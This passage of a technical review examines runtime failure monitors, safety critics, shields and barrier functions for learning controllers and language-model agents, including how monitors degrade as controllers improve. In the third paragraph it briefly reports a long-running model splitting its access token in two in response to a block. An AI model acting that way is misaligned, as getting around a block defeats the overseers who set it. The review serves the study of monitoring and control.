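When the monitor stops an attempt, the developers can't observe whether it would have failed, so the attempt has no label. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts would fail, and the monitor stops 45 of these along with 5 that would have succeeded. The 50 attempts that run to the end include only 5 failures, so the arm's failure rate appears to be 10% instead of 50%. If the developers leave out the stopped attempts, the training data lose the 45 failures that the monitor caught. If they count all the stopped attempts as failures, the 5 false alarms are mislabelled, and training on them reinforces the monitor's mistakes.

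Huang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment has this problem. Their monitor ended attempts that it rated as near-certain failures, which let the robot policy reach the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions. They retrained the monitor only on completed attempts. The monitor ended no attempts during the first two training steps, so the outcomes from those steps were complete. After that, if it ended an attempt that would have succeeded, that attempt could not be used to correct it.

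When failures do little harm, as with plastic cups, developers can let a random tenth of the flagged attempts continue and count each of these ten times in training. This gives an unbiased estimate of what would have happened without blocking, though a noisy one if there are few alarms. Developers can't do this when failures would cause real harm. The rest of a blocked run doesn't show what would have happened without the block, because the controller may respond to it, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split its access token in two.

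### A hard task, a weak model or a bad run

Even with correct labels, a monitor can predict failure well without detecting that anything is going wrong, by using shortcuts such as elapsed time. Two late-2026 studies of language-model agents measured two other shortcuts, task difficulty and model identity.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two programming tasks to explain the problem. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Giving every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard one 0.9 yields an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But these scores can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, so the AUROC within each task is exactly 0.5.

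Comparisons within a task barely affect the usual figure. If *w* is the share of failure–success pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, then

overall AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within those pairs) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC in all other pairs).

In a collection of 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, *w* was 0.00025. Improving a monitor from guessing to perfection within each task would therefore raise its overall AUROC by only about 0.0001. A score based only on how often each model had failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the run reached 0.686 overall after five turns, but only 0.543 within a task. By turn 20, the within-task figure had risen to 0.653, so signs of failure appeared as the runs went on.

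Activation probes had the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested them on two open models in the first ten turns of a run and found average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. Yet the same activations identified the code repository the agent was working on, in some cases perfectly. A probe can therefore appear to predict failure when it is detecting the task instead.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, used 3,492 runs in which seven recent models each tried to fix the same 500 software problems. Their predictors read the record of a run without being told which model had produced it. Most were simple statistical models of word frequencies, though they also trained a small language model. For the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps, they compared the predictors with scores that ignored the run:

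| Basis of the score | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 16 other models failed the problem | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Which model made the attempt | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Text of the last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 |
| Text of the whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

The text predictors seem to have learned roughly which models were weak. They ranked a pair correctly about 68% of the time when a weaker model failed a problem that a stronger one solved, but only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the stronger model was the one that failed. Adding the full-text predictor to the scores for difficulty and model identity changed the overall AUROC by −0.001.

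Shi and Assunção found large differences between attempts at the same problem in a separate set, where two older Llama models tried each of 522 problems at least four times. Problem difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between repeated attempts accounted for 42%. Many failures were therefore bad runs by a model that could solve the problem, and a second try might have worked. A retry helps much less if the task is too hard or the model too weak. Some of the 42% may also be luck that no monitor could foresee by step 20.

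Both studies predict whether an agent will complete its task, not whether it will do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that, in one of their collections, a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping runs early to save computation became worthwhile. A weaker signal could justify intervening if the potential harm were serious enough.

Their results also suggest that the failures of more capable models are harder to predict from the run. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.662. It was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These per-model figures are rough because the collection had only 1,000 usable pairs, about 60 per model. The much larger Llama collection showed a smaller difference in the same direction. After ten turns, the AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter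 version and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Neither comparison follows one model through training, but both agree with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see.

In a monitor trained on many checkpoints, the checkpoint could be a confound, as model identity was for Shi and Assunção. Suppose that the developers of the glass-stacking arm combine 100 rollouts from day two, of which 80 failed, with 100 from a later checkpoint, of which 10 failed. Scoring every day-two rollout 1 and every later one 0 gives an AUROC of 0.85, although these scores cannot separate failures from successes within either checkpoint. A monitor might be able to tell the checkpoints apart just from the jerky movement of the day-two arm. If it relied on this cue, it would score well in development but give the smooth, finished arm a low risk even as a glass began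 to slip. To check for this, the developers would have to compare the monitor's scores for failures and successes from the same checkpoint and the same starting position.

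## Which of a monitor's predictions stay true when the controller changes?

A monitor trained on the day-two arm can still be right on day thirty if what it predicts doesn't depend on the arm's skill. Suppose the arm is holding a glass. A monitor could predict whether the next movement breaks a fixed speed limit, and a movement that breaks it on day two also breaks it on day thirty. A monitor could instead predict whether this arm will drop the glass if it carries on, which depends on how well the arm has learned to hold glasses. Or it could predict whether a simple backup routine, which lowers the glass to the table and lets go, could still save the glass. The routine never learns, so the answer depends only on the position and motion of the arm and the glass.

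The labels developers choose determine which of these the monitor learns. Most robot monitors learn from the outcomes of the controller's rollouts, so they predict what that particular controller will do.

### Breaking a fixed rule

The forbidden zone in the Pong experiment was a fixed rule, and so is a ban on deleting files without permission. As the controller learns, the correct answer for each case stays the same and only the mix of cases changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The usual correction is to retrain the monitor, weighting each old example by how common its kind is now relative to before. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) tries to extend this correction to harder cases.

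Even without retraining, there is a limit to how much worse a frozen monitor can get. Write *x* for a situation together with the proposed action. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of its time that the old controller spends at *x*, and *q*(*x*) the same share for the new controller. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the monitor is wrong about *x* and 0 if it is right. The monitor and the rule are both fixed, so *e*(*x*) is the same for both controllers, and

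old error = Σ *p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

new error = Σ *q*(*x*) × *e*(*x*).

Now let *B* be the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which is the factor by which the most-increased situation has become more common. Then *q*(*x*) is never more than *B* × *p*(*x*), so

new error ≤ Σ *B* × *p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*) = *B* × old error.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) derives the same factor, *B*. Suppose the arm spends 1% of its time above the fifth glass on day two and 20% on day thirty, and no other region's share of the time has grown by as large a factor. Then *B* is 20, and a monitor that was wrong in 0.5% of the day-two frames is wrong in at most 10% of the day-thirty frames. It reaches 10% only if all its day-two errors were above the fifth glass. If the day-two error was 5%, the bound is 100% and therefore useless.

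A low overall error can also hide missed violations. In early Pong training, one frame in 166 broke the rule, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been wrong only 0.6% of the time. Developers can avoid this problem by applying the same derivation to rule-breaking actions alone. The share of violations the monitor misses then grows by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio among the violations.

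The bound fails completely if the new controller enters situations that the old one never entered. There *p*(*x*) is zero and *B* is infinite. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) deals with this by giving the unfamiliar part a term of its own. If η is the share of the new controller's time spent in situations the old one never reached, and *B* covers only the familiar ones, then

new error ≤ *B* × old error + η.

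η is 0.6 for an arm that never got past the second glass on day two and later spends 60% of its time above it. The monitor may well do better than that in the new situations, since a speed limit is the same at any height, but we can't prove that from the old data. Reweighting the old data doesn't help, because it has no examples of those situations.

Developers need recordings of the new controller to estimate *B* and η, but the recordings don't need labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which no amount of labelled old data can replace these recordings, even if no input has become more than twice as common. No two camera frames are identical, so developers have to group similar frames before counting them. The bound then assumes that the monitor is wrong equally often on the old and new frames in each group.

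The monitor must also receive everything the rule refers to. Suppose the rule limits grip force, but the monitor has only a camera. If the arm usually squeezed too hard in a certain pose on day two but no longer does on day thirty, the best prediction from a picture of that pose changes even though the rule stays the same.

### Failing under the current controller

A safety critic's score assumes that the controller continues as usual after the action in question. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define this score, *Q*, for a situation *s* and an action *a* by

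*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *I*(*s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*)) × γ × average of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

*I*(*s*) is 1 if *s* is already a failure and 0 otherwise, so a failure always scores 1. In any other situation, the score is the average score one step later, multiplied by a discount γ that makes distant failures count for less. The next situation *s*′ depends on the physics of the world, and the controller chooses the next action *a*′. The controller also affects the score through every later action, because *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is defined the same way.

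*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same equation and points out that if γ is 1 and every attempt ends at its first failure, *Q* is exactly the probability of failing. It defines *Q* for the "current policy" and updates the critic after every step the robot takes. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), a monitor for robots that learn by imitation, replaces the probability with the smallest safety margin along the rest of the run, which depends on the controller in the same way.

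A robot walking along a ledge shows how much this can matter. It has five steps left, and a slip at any step is a failure. With γ at 1, the chance of failure is the chance of slipping now, plus the chance of not slipping now multiplied by the chance of failing later. The table applies this formula to a clumsy controller and a skilled one.

| Steps left | Failure if each step slips 20% of the time | Failure if each step slips 0.1% of the time |
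|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.5% |

A perfect monitor of the clumsy controller scores the start of the ledge at 67%. If the monitor stays frozen while the robot learns to walk, it overstates the risk by a factor of about 135. With an alarm threshold of 50%, it would go off at the start of every walk, and 199 of every 200 alarms would be false. The visiting-frequency bound does not protect against this error. Both controllers start every walk at the same place, so that situation is no more common than before, but the correct score for it has changed.

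In this example, more steps left means more risk for both controllers, so the order of the scores stays the same and a new threshold would fix the monitor. That depends on the robot improving evenly. Suppose it also has to cross a patch of ice, where the clumsy controller falls 36% of the time. If training makes the robot skilled on the ledge but no better on ice, the ice is now far more dangerous than the ledge, but the old monitor still ranks the ledge as more dangerous. Some failure predictors also take the checkpoint as an input, so their scores can change with the controller.

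Srinivasan and colleagues warn of the same problem in data collected over a whole training run. If the data includes rollouts of a random controller from the start of training, a careful action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. To fix this, they block any action that the critic scores above a limit and train the critic on the rollouts of this restricted controller. The actions that follow a safe action in the data are then usually safe too.

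Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic in simulated settings where failure was acceptable, then used it as a blocker while the controller learned a harder version of the task. Their algorithm for this second phase updates the controller but not the critic. With the critic, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4. Without it, the robot fell about three times as often. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube further than before, using the critic led to the fewest drops, but the hand performed worse than with unrestricted learning, and they describe the result as overly cautious. The cube result fits the ledge example, although a harder task can also make a critic cautious in other ways. Their proof of safety assumes that the critic is exactly right wherever it has data, and that its data cover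 everything the controller meets later.

### Guarantees for one controller

Statistical guarantees don't solve this problem, because they also apply to one fixed controller. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained failure predictors for a drone that avoids obstacles using a depth camera and for a robot arm that grasps objects. They run the controller in *N* environments, such as rooms with different obstacles, and record whether it fails in each. With probability 1 − δ, the predictor's error in new environments from the same source is then at most

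training error + √((*D* + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*)),

where *D* measures how far training moved the predictor from where it started. The bound covers a predictor drawn at random from a range of similar ones, and averages over that draw. For example, if *D* is 10 and δ is 1%, the second term adds about 10 percentage points with 1,000 environments and about 3 with 10,000.

Like the false-alarm bounds computed from held-back successes, this bound doesn't carry over to a later checkpoint. Each environment's label records whether this particular controller succeeded or failed in it, so more rollouts of the old drone, however many, would only make the bound more precise for the old controller. Developers have to run the retrained drone to get a guarantee for it.

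### Recovering with a fixed backup

If developers replace the learning controller in the critic's equation with a fixed backup, the correct prediction no longer changes during training. The monitor then predicts whether the backup would fail if it took over after the proposed action. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) instead assumes that the best possible controller takes over, so an action counts as unsafe only if failure has already happened or become unavoidable. This prediction is also independent of the current controller, and no correct blocker could allow more actions. But nobody has the best possible controller for most tasks, so a particular backup is usually the practical choice.

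Here, a good score means only that the backup could still avoid failure, not that the current controller will. The arm may be about to throw the glass across the room, and the score stays good until the arm passes the last point from which the lowering routine could save the glass. A monitor of this kind therefore has to be able to block the action and hand control to the backup. If it only gave a warning, the warning could come too late for anyone to respond.

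*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) turned this into an algorithm that uses a simulator as the monitor. Before each action, the computer simulates the learned controller's proposed action, then simulates the backup from the resulting state for up to *N* steps. If the backup safely reaches a state where it can remain safe forever within those steps, such as a cart at rest with its pole upright, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup's action. The learned controller regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes.

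The proof has two cases. Suppose the backup can recover from the current state. If the learned controller's proposal passes the check, the backup can recover from the next state too, because that is what the check tested. If the proposal fails, the backup acts, moving the system one step along a recovery that the computer has already found. Either way, the backup can still recover after the step, so a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. The proof requires no assumptions about the learned controller, so it would still hold if developers replaced the controller with a later checkpoint at every step.

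Bastani tested the method on the cart and pole, where the cart had to move right while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The backup consisted of a learned network that brought the cart back towards rest and a simple formula that kept the pole balanced there. The researcher ran three versions of the controller, first for 200 steps, the length used in training, and then for 1,000:

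| Controller | Safety over 200 steps | Safety over 1,000 steps | Distance covered over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 100% | nearly 0% | most |
| With the full backup | 100% | 100% | less |
| With a backup that can only balance | 100% | 100% | least |

Safety here is the share of visited states in which the pole was within its limit. The learned controller looked perfectly safe under its training conditions, but not in the longer runs. This experiment tested the shield on longer runs with the same learned controller, so the support for using the shield with later checkpoints comes from the proof.

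The proof requires an exact simulator and a world without randomness. For the cart and pole, Bastani also had to approximate the equations of motion to calculate where the balancing formula was safe, so strictly speaking the guarantee didn't apply even there. Software agents can sometimes use a simpler backup and restore the last snapshot of the system. This undoes overwriting a file but not emailing it to a stranger, however capable the agent is.

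### Barrier functions from an existing controller

A control barrier function replaces the simulation at each step with a single number. The number is above zero in every forbidden state, and wherever it is at or below zero, at least one available action keeps it from rising above zero. A system that always takes such an action never reaches a forbidden state. A function with this property is hard to find, especially when the motors have limited power.

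So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, showed that any existing controller supplies one. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 100 metres, and let *h* be 100 minus its altitude, so that *h* is above zero only when the aircraft is too low. From its present position, the old controller would fly at 300, 180, 140 and then 220 metres, and stay there. The values of *h* are −200, −80, −40 and −120. The barrier function *V* is the highest value from now on, which is −40. In symbols,

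*V*(*x*) = the maximum of *h* over all future times, if the old controller flies from *x*.

*V* stays at −40 until the aircraft has passed its lowest point, then falls to −120. It cannot rise while the old controller is flying, because the remaining flight only gets shorter. So wherever *V* is at or below zero, at least one action keeps it there, namely the one the old controller would choose.

The new controller doesn't have to choose that action. A filter changes its proposed action as little as possible while limiting how fast *V* can rise, and the limit tightens as *V* approaches zero. So and colleagues prove that the new controller, with this filter, stays safe when it starts in any state from which the old controller would have stayed safe. They tested two simple systems, a point mass and a Segway (a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance), deliberately using a different controller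 from the one that had produced the barrier. They also tested a simulated F-16 fighter jet with a controller that commanded it to dive nose-first into the ground. The learned barrier kept the jet safe across a larger region of starting states than the other methods did.

These tests come close to what an early monitor needs, since the barrier comes from one controller and guards another. But the new controllers weren't later checkpoints of the old ones, and the proof, like Bastani's, requires an accurate model of how the system moves.

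*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses another kind of barrier function, which certifies one particular controller. Its condition applies to the action that controller actually takes, whereas a control barrier function only requires that some safe action exists. Further training changes the controller's actions, so it can invalidate a frozen certificate, just as it can make a frozen safety critic's predictions wrong.

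### The price of a weak backup

The monitor's prediction about its backup stays true, but it may be far too cautious. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop, so the monitor has to intervene as soon as an obstacle is closer than that. A driver who can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs only 25 metres. The monitor correctly predicts that its backup couldn't stop in 60 metres, but this driver could, so the intervention is unnecessary. Similarly, if the backup is a lowering routine that can't rescue a tilted glass, the monitor would raise an alarm on day thirty even though the arm has learned to nudge the glass straight.

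Bastani's weakest backup is an extreme case, because it could only balance the pole near rest, so the cart could hardly move. Another example, from So and colleagues, is a mass with limited acceleration that must not pass a wall. Within one common family of hand-designed barriers, the only valid choice forbids all movement towards the wall, however far away the mass is. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, start from a cautious barrier of this sort and train a network to enlarge the region it allows.

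A controller early in training is therefore a poor backup. If a robot arm still drops glasses from most positions on its second day of training, a barrier based on it would allow almost nothing. Before training starts, developers can instead write a backup routine that brakes, hovers or puts the glass down, and the resulting monitor works from the first rollout.

They can also improve a weak backup controller over repeated rounds. In simulation, So and colleagues began with a controller that flew two quadcopters in circles and ignored a moving obstacle. They learned a barrier from this controller, then treated the controller plus filter as a new, safer controller and learned another barrier from that. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, and 90% lower than with the next best method.

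A monitor built for one backup may not work with another. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup alongside the main controller and, while the backup is learning, uses the current version to define the set of safe actions. A backup that is better overall can still be worse in a few situations, and the old monitor would let the controller enter them even though only the old backup could recover. The simplest precaution is to keep using the old backup with the old monitor.

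The handover can be dangerous too. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone whose emergency landing could put it in trees or on a road. The lowering routine could be dangerous in the same way if there is already a glass underneath. The paper's controller plans each move so that a safe fallback remains possible.

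### When the score comes from a network

With a simulator, developers can check the backup from any state that comes up, including states that no earlier controller reached. They usually have no accurate simulator for a real robot arm or a camera image, so they have to train a network to predict the result. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a suitable score for a given controller. The score rewards reaching a known safe region without an accident, and gives more credit for arriving sooner.

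Learning brings back the problem of coverage. Whether the backup can rescue the fifth glass has a fixed answer, but a network trained on day-two data may never have seen an example. The visiting-frequency bound then applies, and it still fails in new situations. Developers can partly get around this by starting the backup from positions they set up themselves. For example, they could place the fifth glass by hand and run the lowering routine before the arm has learned to get that far.

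The learning error a monitor can tolerate depends on the gap between the values of safe and doomed states. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) calculates this tolerance for a network that estimates how long the best possible controller could stay safe. Each safe step earns one point, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for every step into the future. A state from which the controller can stay safe forever is worth 100 points, while one from which failure is unavoidable within ten steps is worth at most 9.6. The network could therefore be wrong by up to about 45 points and still separate the two groups, provided that its error stayed within this limit in every state.

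In practice, their networks didn't achieve this. Tan and colleagues trained several versions on the cart and pole and measured the share of states in which each network met the conditions for a barrier function. A standard network reached 48%. A version that could only output values in the possible range reached 75%. Its controller scored a perfect 500 in all five training runs, so good performance at the task was no evidence of a valid barrier. This version also declared only 48% of states safe, down from 77%, so part of the improvement came with extra caution. They got better validity by also training the network on examples of forbidden states.

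*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that a network can satisfy the conditions at every training point and still violate them between those points. Likewise, So and colleagues claim no safety guarantee for a learned barrier until someone has verified it, which requires a model of the system. Without a model, developers can still check the conditions in the states that the system visits. Yu and colleagues do this during operation by comparing the barrier's value at successive moments and raising a warning if it changes in a way the conditions forbid. The warning can come before any accident and needs no failure label. However, the check covers only the states that the current controller visits, so an absence of warnings on day two gives little information about day thirty.

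## Can the failures of earlier agents predict those of the final agent?

A failure predictor fitted to an unfinished controller gives the wrong probabilities once the controller has improved, but it may still rank situations correctly from most to least dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, relied on this ranking to test finished reinforcement-learning agents that hardly ever fail. They trained a failure predictor on records from each agent's own training, when failures were more common, and used it to choose which situations to test the finished agent in.

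One task is to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Five agents trained for roughly 275,000 episodes each, and the median agent then fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran that agent for 300,000 random episodes, more than it had trained for, would still have a 6.5% chance of never seeing it fall. In the other task, the agent drives a car in a racing simulator and fails if it hits a wall. The median agent hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes.

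### What goes into the predictor

Each record from training contains a starting situation *x*, a description θ of the agent at that moment, and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In the driving task, *x* is a list of 12 numbers that fix the shape of the track. In the humanoid task, it is a standing pose. θ holds the training iteration, as a fraction of the total, and the exploration noise, which is the amount of randomness the training software adds to the agent's actions. With θ as an input, the predictor can learn that the same start was riskier for an earlier or noisier agent. To get a prediction for a finished agent, the tester enters its iteration and sets the noise to zero.

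The predictor outputs a probability of failure, *f*(*x*, θ). Training reduces a penalty of −ln *f* for each failure and −ln(1 − *f*) for each success, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. A small four-layer network was enough for driving. Falls were scarce even in the humanoid's training records, so its predictor takes a weighted average of the outcomes of the 32 most similar recorded starts. If no recorded start is similar, the score moves towards 0.5, which is far above the true risk, so unfamiliar poses rank as dangerous.

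Uesato and colleagues left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 of about 270,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes. For the humanoid, they also searched for failures in the checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate instead of the last one, so some of the records may come from agents later than the one they tested. For the glass-stacking arm, this would be like training a predictor on days ten to thirty and using it on about day thirty, which is much easier than predicting day thirty from day two.

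### Searching for failures

To find a failure, the tester draws many random starts (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid), scores them all, and runs the agent only from the one with the highest score. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws a new batch and repeats. This saves time because scoring a start takes far less computation than running the agent. The table shows the median and range, over five agents, of the number of episodes each method needed to find one failure.

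| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | found none | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The ranking was good even among the highest scores. When Uesato and colleagues drew ten times as many starts per batch, and so tested only higher-scoring ones, the median search fell from 33 episodes to 11 for the humanoid and from 5 to 3 for driving. If the highest scores had been flukes, stricter selection would have made the search slower.

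The same figures show that these scores would make a poor alarm. The median humanoid agent stayed up about 32 times out of 33 even when started from the highest-scoring of 10,000 poses. A tester who needs a single fall can accept that, but an operator who cancelled every such run would nearly always cancel unnecessarily.

### Estimating the failure rate

A developer usually also wants to know how often the agent fails. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails from one hard start in 1,000 and never from any other. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, so a tester who runs 100,000 random episodes can expect only one failure.

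Importance sampling means testing the hard starts more often and then correcting for it. If the tester uses hard starts for half of the 100,000 runs, hard starts are 50 times as common as usual, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. The tester can now expect 50 failures, which add up to 50 × 1/50 = 1. Dividing by 100,000 gives the right rate, based on 50 failures instead of one.

In general, let *p*(*x*) be how often start *x* normally occurs and *q*(*x*) how often the tester chooses it. *C* is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. After *n* runs,

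estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *C* × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Write *F*(*x*) for the true chance of failing from *x*. The average contribution of a run is

Σ *q*(*x*) × *F*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *F*(*x*),

which is the true failure rate. Because *q* cancels out, the estimate is right on average however the tester chooses the starts. The one exception is a start from which the agent can fail but which the tester never chooses. There *q*(*x*) is zero, and those failures are missing from the sum.

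Uesato and colleagues derive *q* from the predictor. They draw a normal start, keep it with probability √*f*, and otherwise draw again. They prove that the square root gives the smallest random error if the predictor is exactly right.

A wrong predictor makes the estimate less efficient. Suppose it rates the hard starts as safe, so that only one run in 1,000 is hard. That is ten times rarer than usual, so each failure counts as 10. In 100,000 runs, the tester makes about 100 hard ones and can expect 0.1 failures. About nine testers in ten would see no failure and report a rate of zero, while most of the others would report 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The average over all testers is still correct, and any one of them could get a good estimate with enough runs. But if the predictor gave the hard starts a score of exactly zero, every tester would report zero, no matter how many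 runs they made.

The driving predictor's last step always outputs a value above zero, so in theory it meets the condition. In practice, a score could still be far too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited runs, this would often make the agent look safer than it is. They suggest also running ordinary random testing, and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs compared with random testing alone.

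They counted the runs needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate within a factor of three of the truth. Driving took 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 without it, and the humanoid took 15,000 and 510,000. These reductions, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller than those in the search for a single failure, but they are better evidence about the predictor as a whole. A search succeeds if the predictor recognises one kind of failure, while a good rate estimate requires reasonable scores for nearly all kinds, because a failure from a start whose risk was badly underrated gets an enormous weight and makes the estimate inaccurate.

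### Relative danger and overall failure rate

Uesato and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why old failures can help. Suppose the true probability of failure is a product,

*f*(*x*, θ) = *g*(*x*) × *h*(θ).

Here *g*(*x*) is how dangerous a start is compared with the average start, and *h*(θ) is how often the agent fails overall. As the agent improves, *h* falls and *g* stays the same.

Suppose the predictor needs 100 failures to learn *g*, and the early agents fail in 1% of episodes. The early agents would supply those failures in 10,000 episodes. The final humanoid agent, which falls once in 110,000 episodes, would need 11 million episodes, or about 40 times the length of its training. The predictor would learn the same *g* from either, so it would learn 1,100 times faster from the early agents.

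The early records don't give *h* for the final agent, but neither use of the predictor needs it. If the predictor's *h* is 1,000 times too high, every score is too high by the same factor, so the order of the starts doesn't change and the search picks the same ones. In the rate estimate, a start's share of the test runs is proportional to *p*(*x*) × √*g*(*x*) × √*h*(θ). The last factor is the same for every start, so it cancels when the shares are scaled to add up to one.

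An alarm threshold does depend on *h*. The table applies the two failure rates to three invented starts.

| Relative danger *g* | Early agent fails (*h* = 1%) | Final agent fails (*h* = 1 in 110,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 1 in 5,500 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1.1 million |

A monitor that learned the values in the middle column and raises an alarm above 10% would flag the first start every time. One in five of those alarms would come before a real failure with the early agent, but only one in 5,500 would with the final agent, and AUROC would not reveal this problem.

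If the product form holds, developers can correct the threshold by rescaling the scores to match the final agent's estimated overall failure rate. For the humanoid, this would take about 15,000 further runs. They could also set the threshold using only the final agent's successful runs, which are plentiful.

Real agents don't follow the product form exactly. If a robot gets better at walking on a ledge but not on ice, as in the earlier example, *g* itself changes. The predictor takes the training iteration as an input, so it could learn this pattern, but only if the records contain enough failures from late in training. A predictor frozen halfway through training would have to extrapolate.

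### A score before the run

The predictor gives one score before the agent starts, so it can't warn of problems that arise during the attempt. For the glass-stacking arm, it could estimate the risk of the whole attempt from where the glasses stand and which way up they are. If the arm then gripped the third glass badly, the score wouldn't change. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) similarly describes the method as a classifier of initial conditions that doesn't apply when a tester has to choose disturbances step by step. It instead proposes reusing what a tester learned on an earlier version of a system when testing the next one, and reports that this can save many samples in simple grid worlds and driving scenarios.

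An operator could still use the score to refuse a dangerous start. The operator might also be able to score the humanoid continuously by treating its pose at each moment as a new start, since Uesato and colleagues took their starting poses from the middle of another agent's runs. They did not test continuous scoring.

### Fifty checkpoints of one agent

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid checkpoints, spaced evenly over training after the initial period. With random testing, 36 of them had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so a tester could only choose among those 36 at random. Using estimates based on the predictor, they chose a checkpoint more than three times as reliable as random testing would give.

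To check the result, they ran each checkpoint for 160,000 episodes, 8 million in total. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last checkpoint wasn't a particularly safe choice. They attribute this to the agent seeing too few failures late in training to steadily learn to avoid them. A later agent can therefore be better at its task on average than an earlier one and still be more likely to have a rare accident.

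This comparison is the closest the study comes to following one predictor through one training run. But the predictor was fitted to records from much of the same period as the checkpoints, so the result doesn't show that a predictor fitted to the first few checkpoints could have predicted the failures of the last.

### Why replaying old failures did worse

A simpler way to use the training records is to run the finished agent from every starting condition in which an earlier version failed. Uesato and colleagues began with the least noisy and most recent failures. For the humanoid, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, compared with 33 using the predictor. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred, and the tester had to go back to random starting conditions.

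An agent can learn to handle the starting positions it has practised without fixing the weakness that made it fail there. Suppose the arm once dropped a glass near the edge of the table, then practised that position until it succeeded. Replaying that position no longer produces a failure, but the arm may still drop a glass two centimetres to the left. A predictor gives a high failure score to the whole region near the edge, including positions the arm has never tried.

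The driving task was hardly a fair test of replay. The agent had trained on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test, which made it about 20 times less likely to crash. Fewer than 20 of the tracks on which it crashed in training could occur in the test, and it completed all of them.

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) reports more mixed results on three other simulated tasks: parking a car, walking with a humanoid body, and driving from camera images. Biagiola and Tonella rebuilt the method of Uesato and colleagues and compared it with replay and with their own search, which changes an old failure step by step to raise the predicted risk. Each method proposed 100 starts. In the two tasks with random variation, a start counted as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs. The table shows the average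 number of failures, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | Random starts | Method of Uesato and colleagues | Altering old failures | Replaying old failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 | 27 | 31 |
| Walking humanoid | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Driving | 1 | 5 | 42 | 13 |

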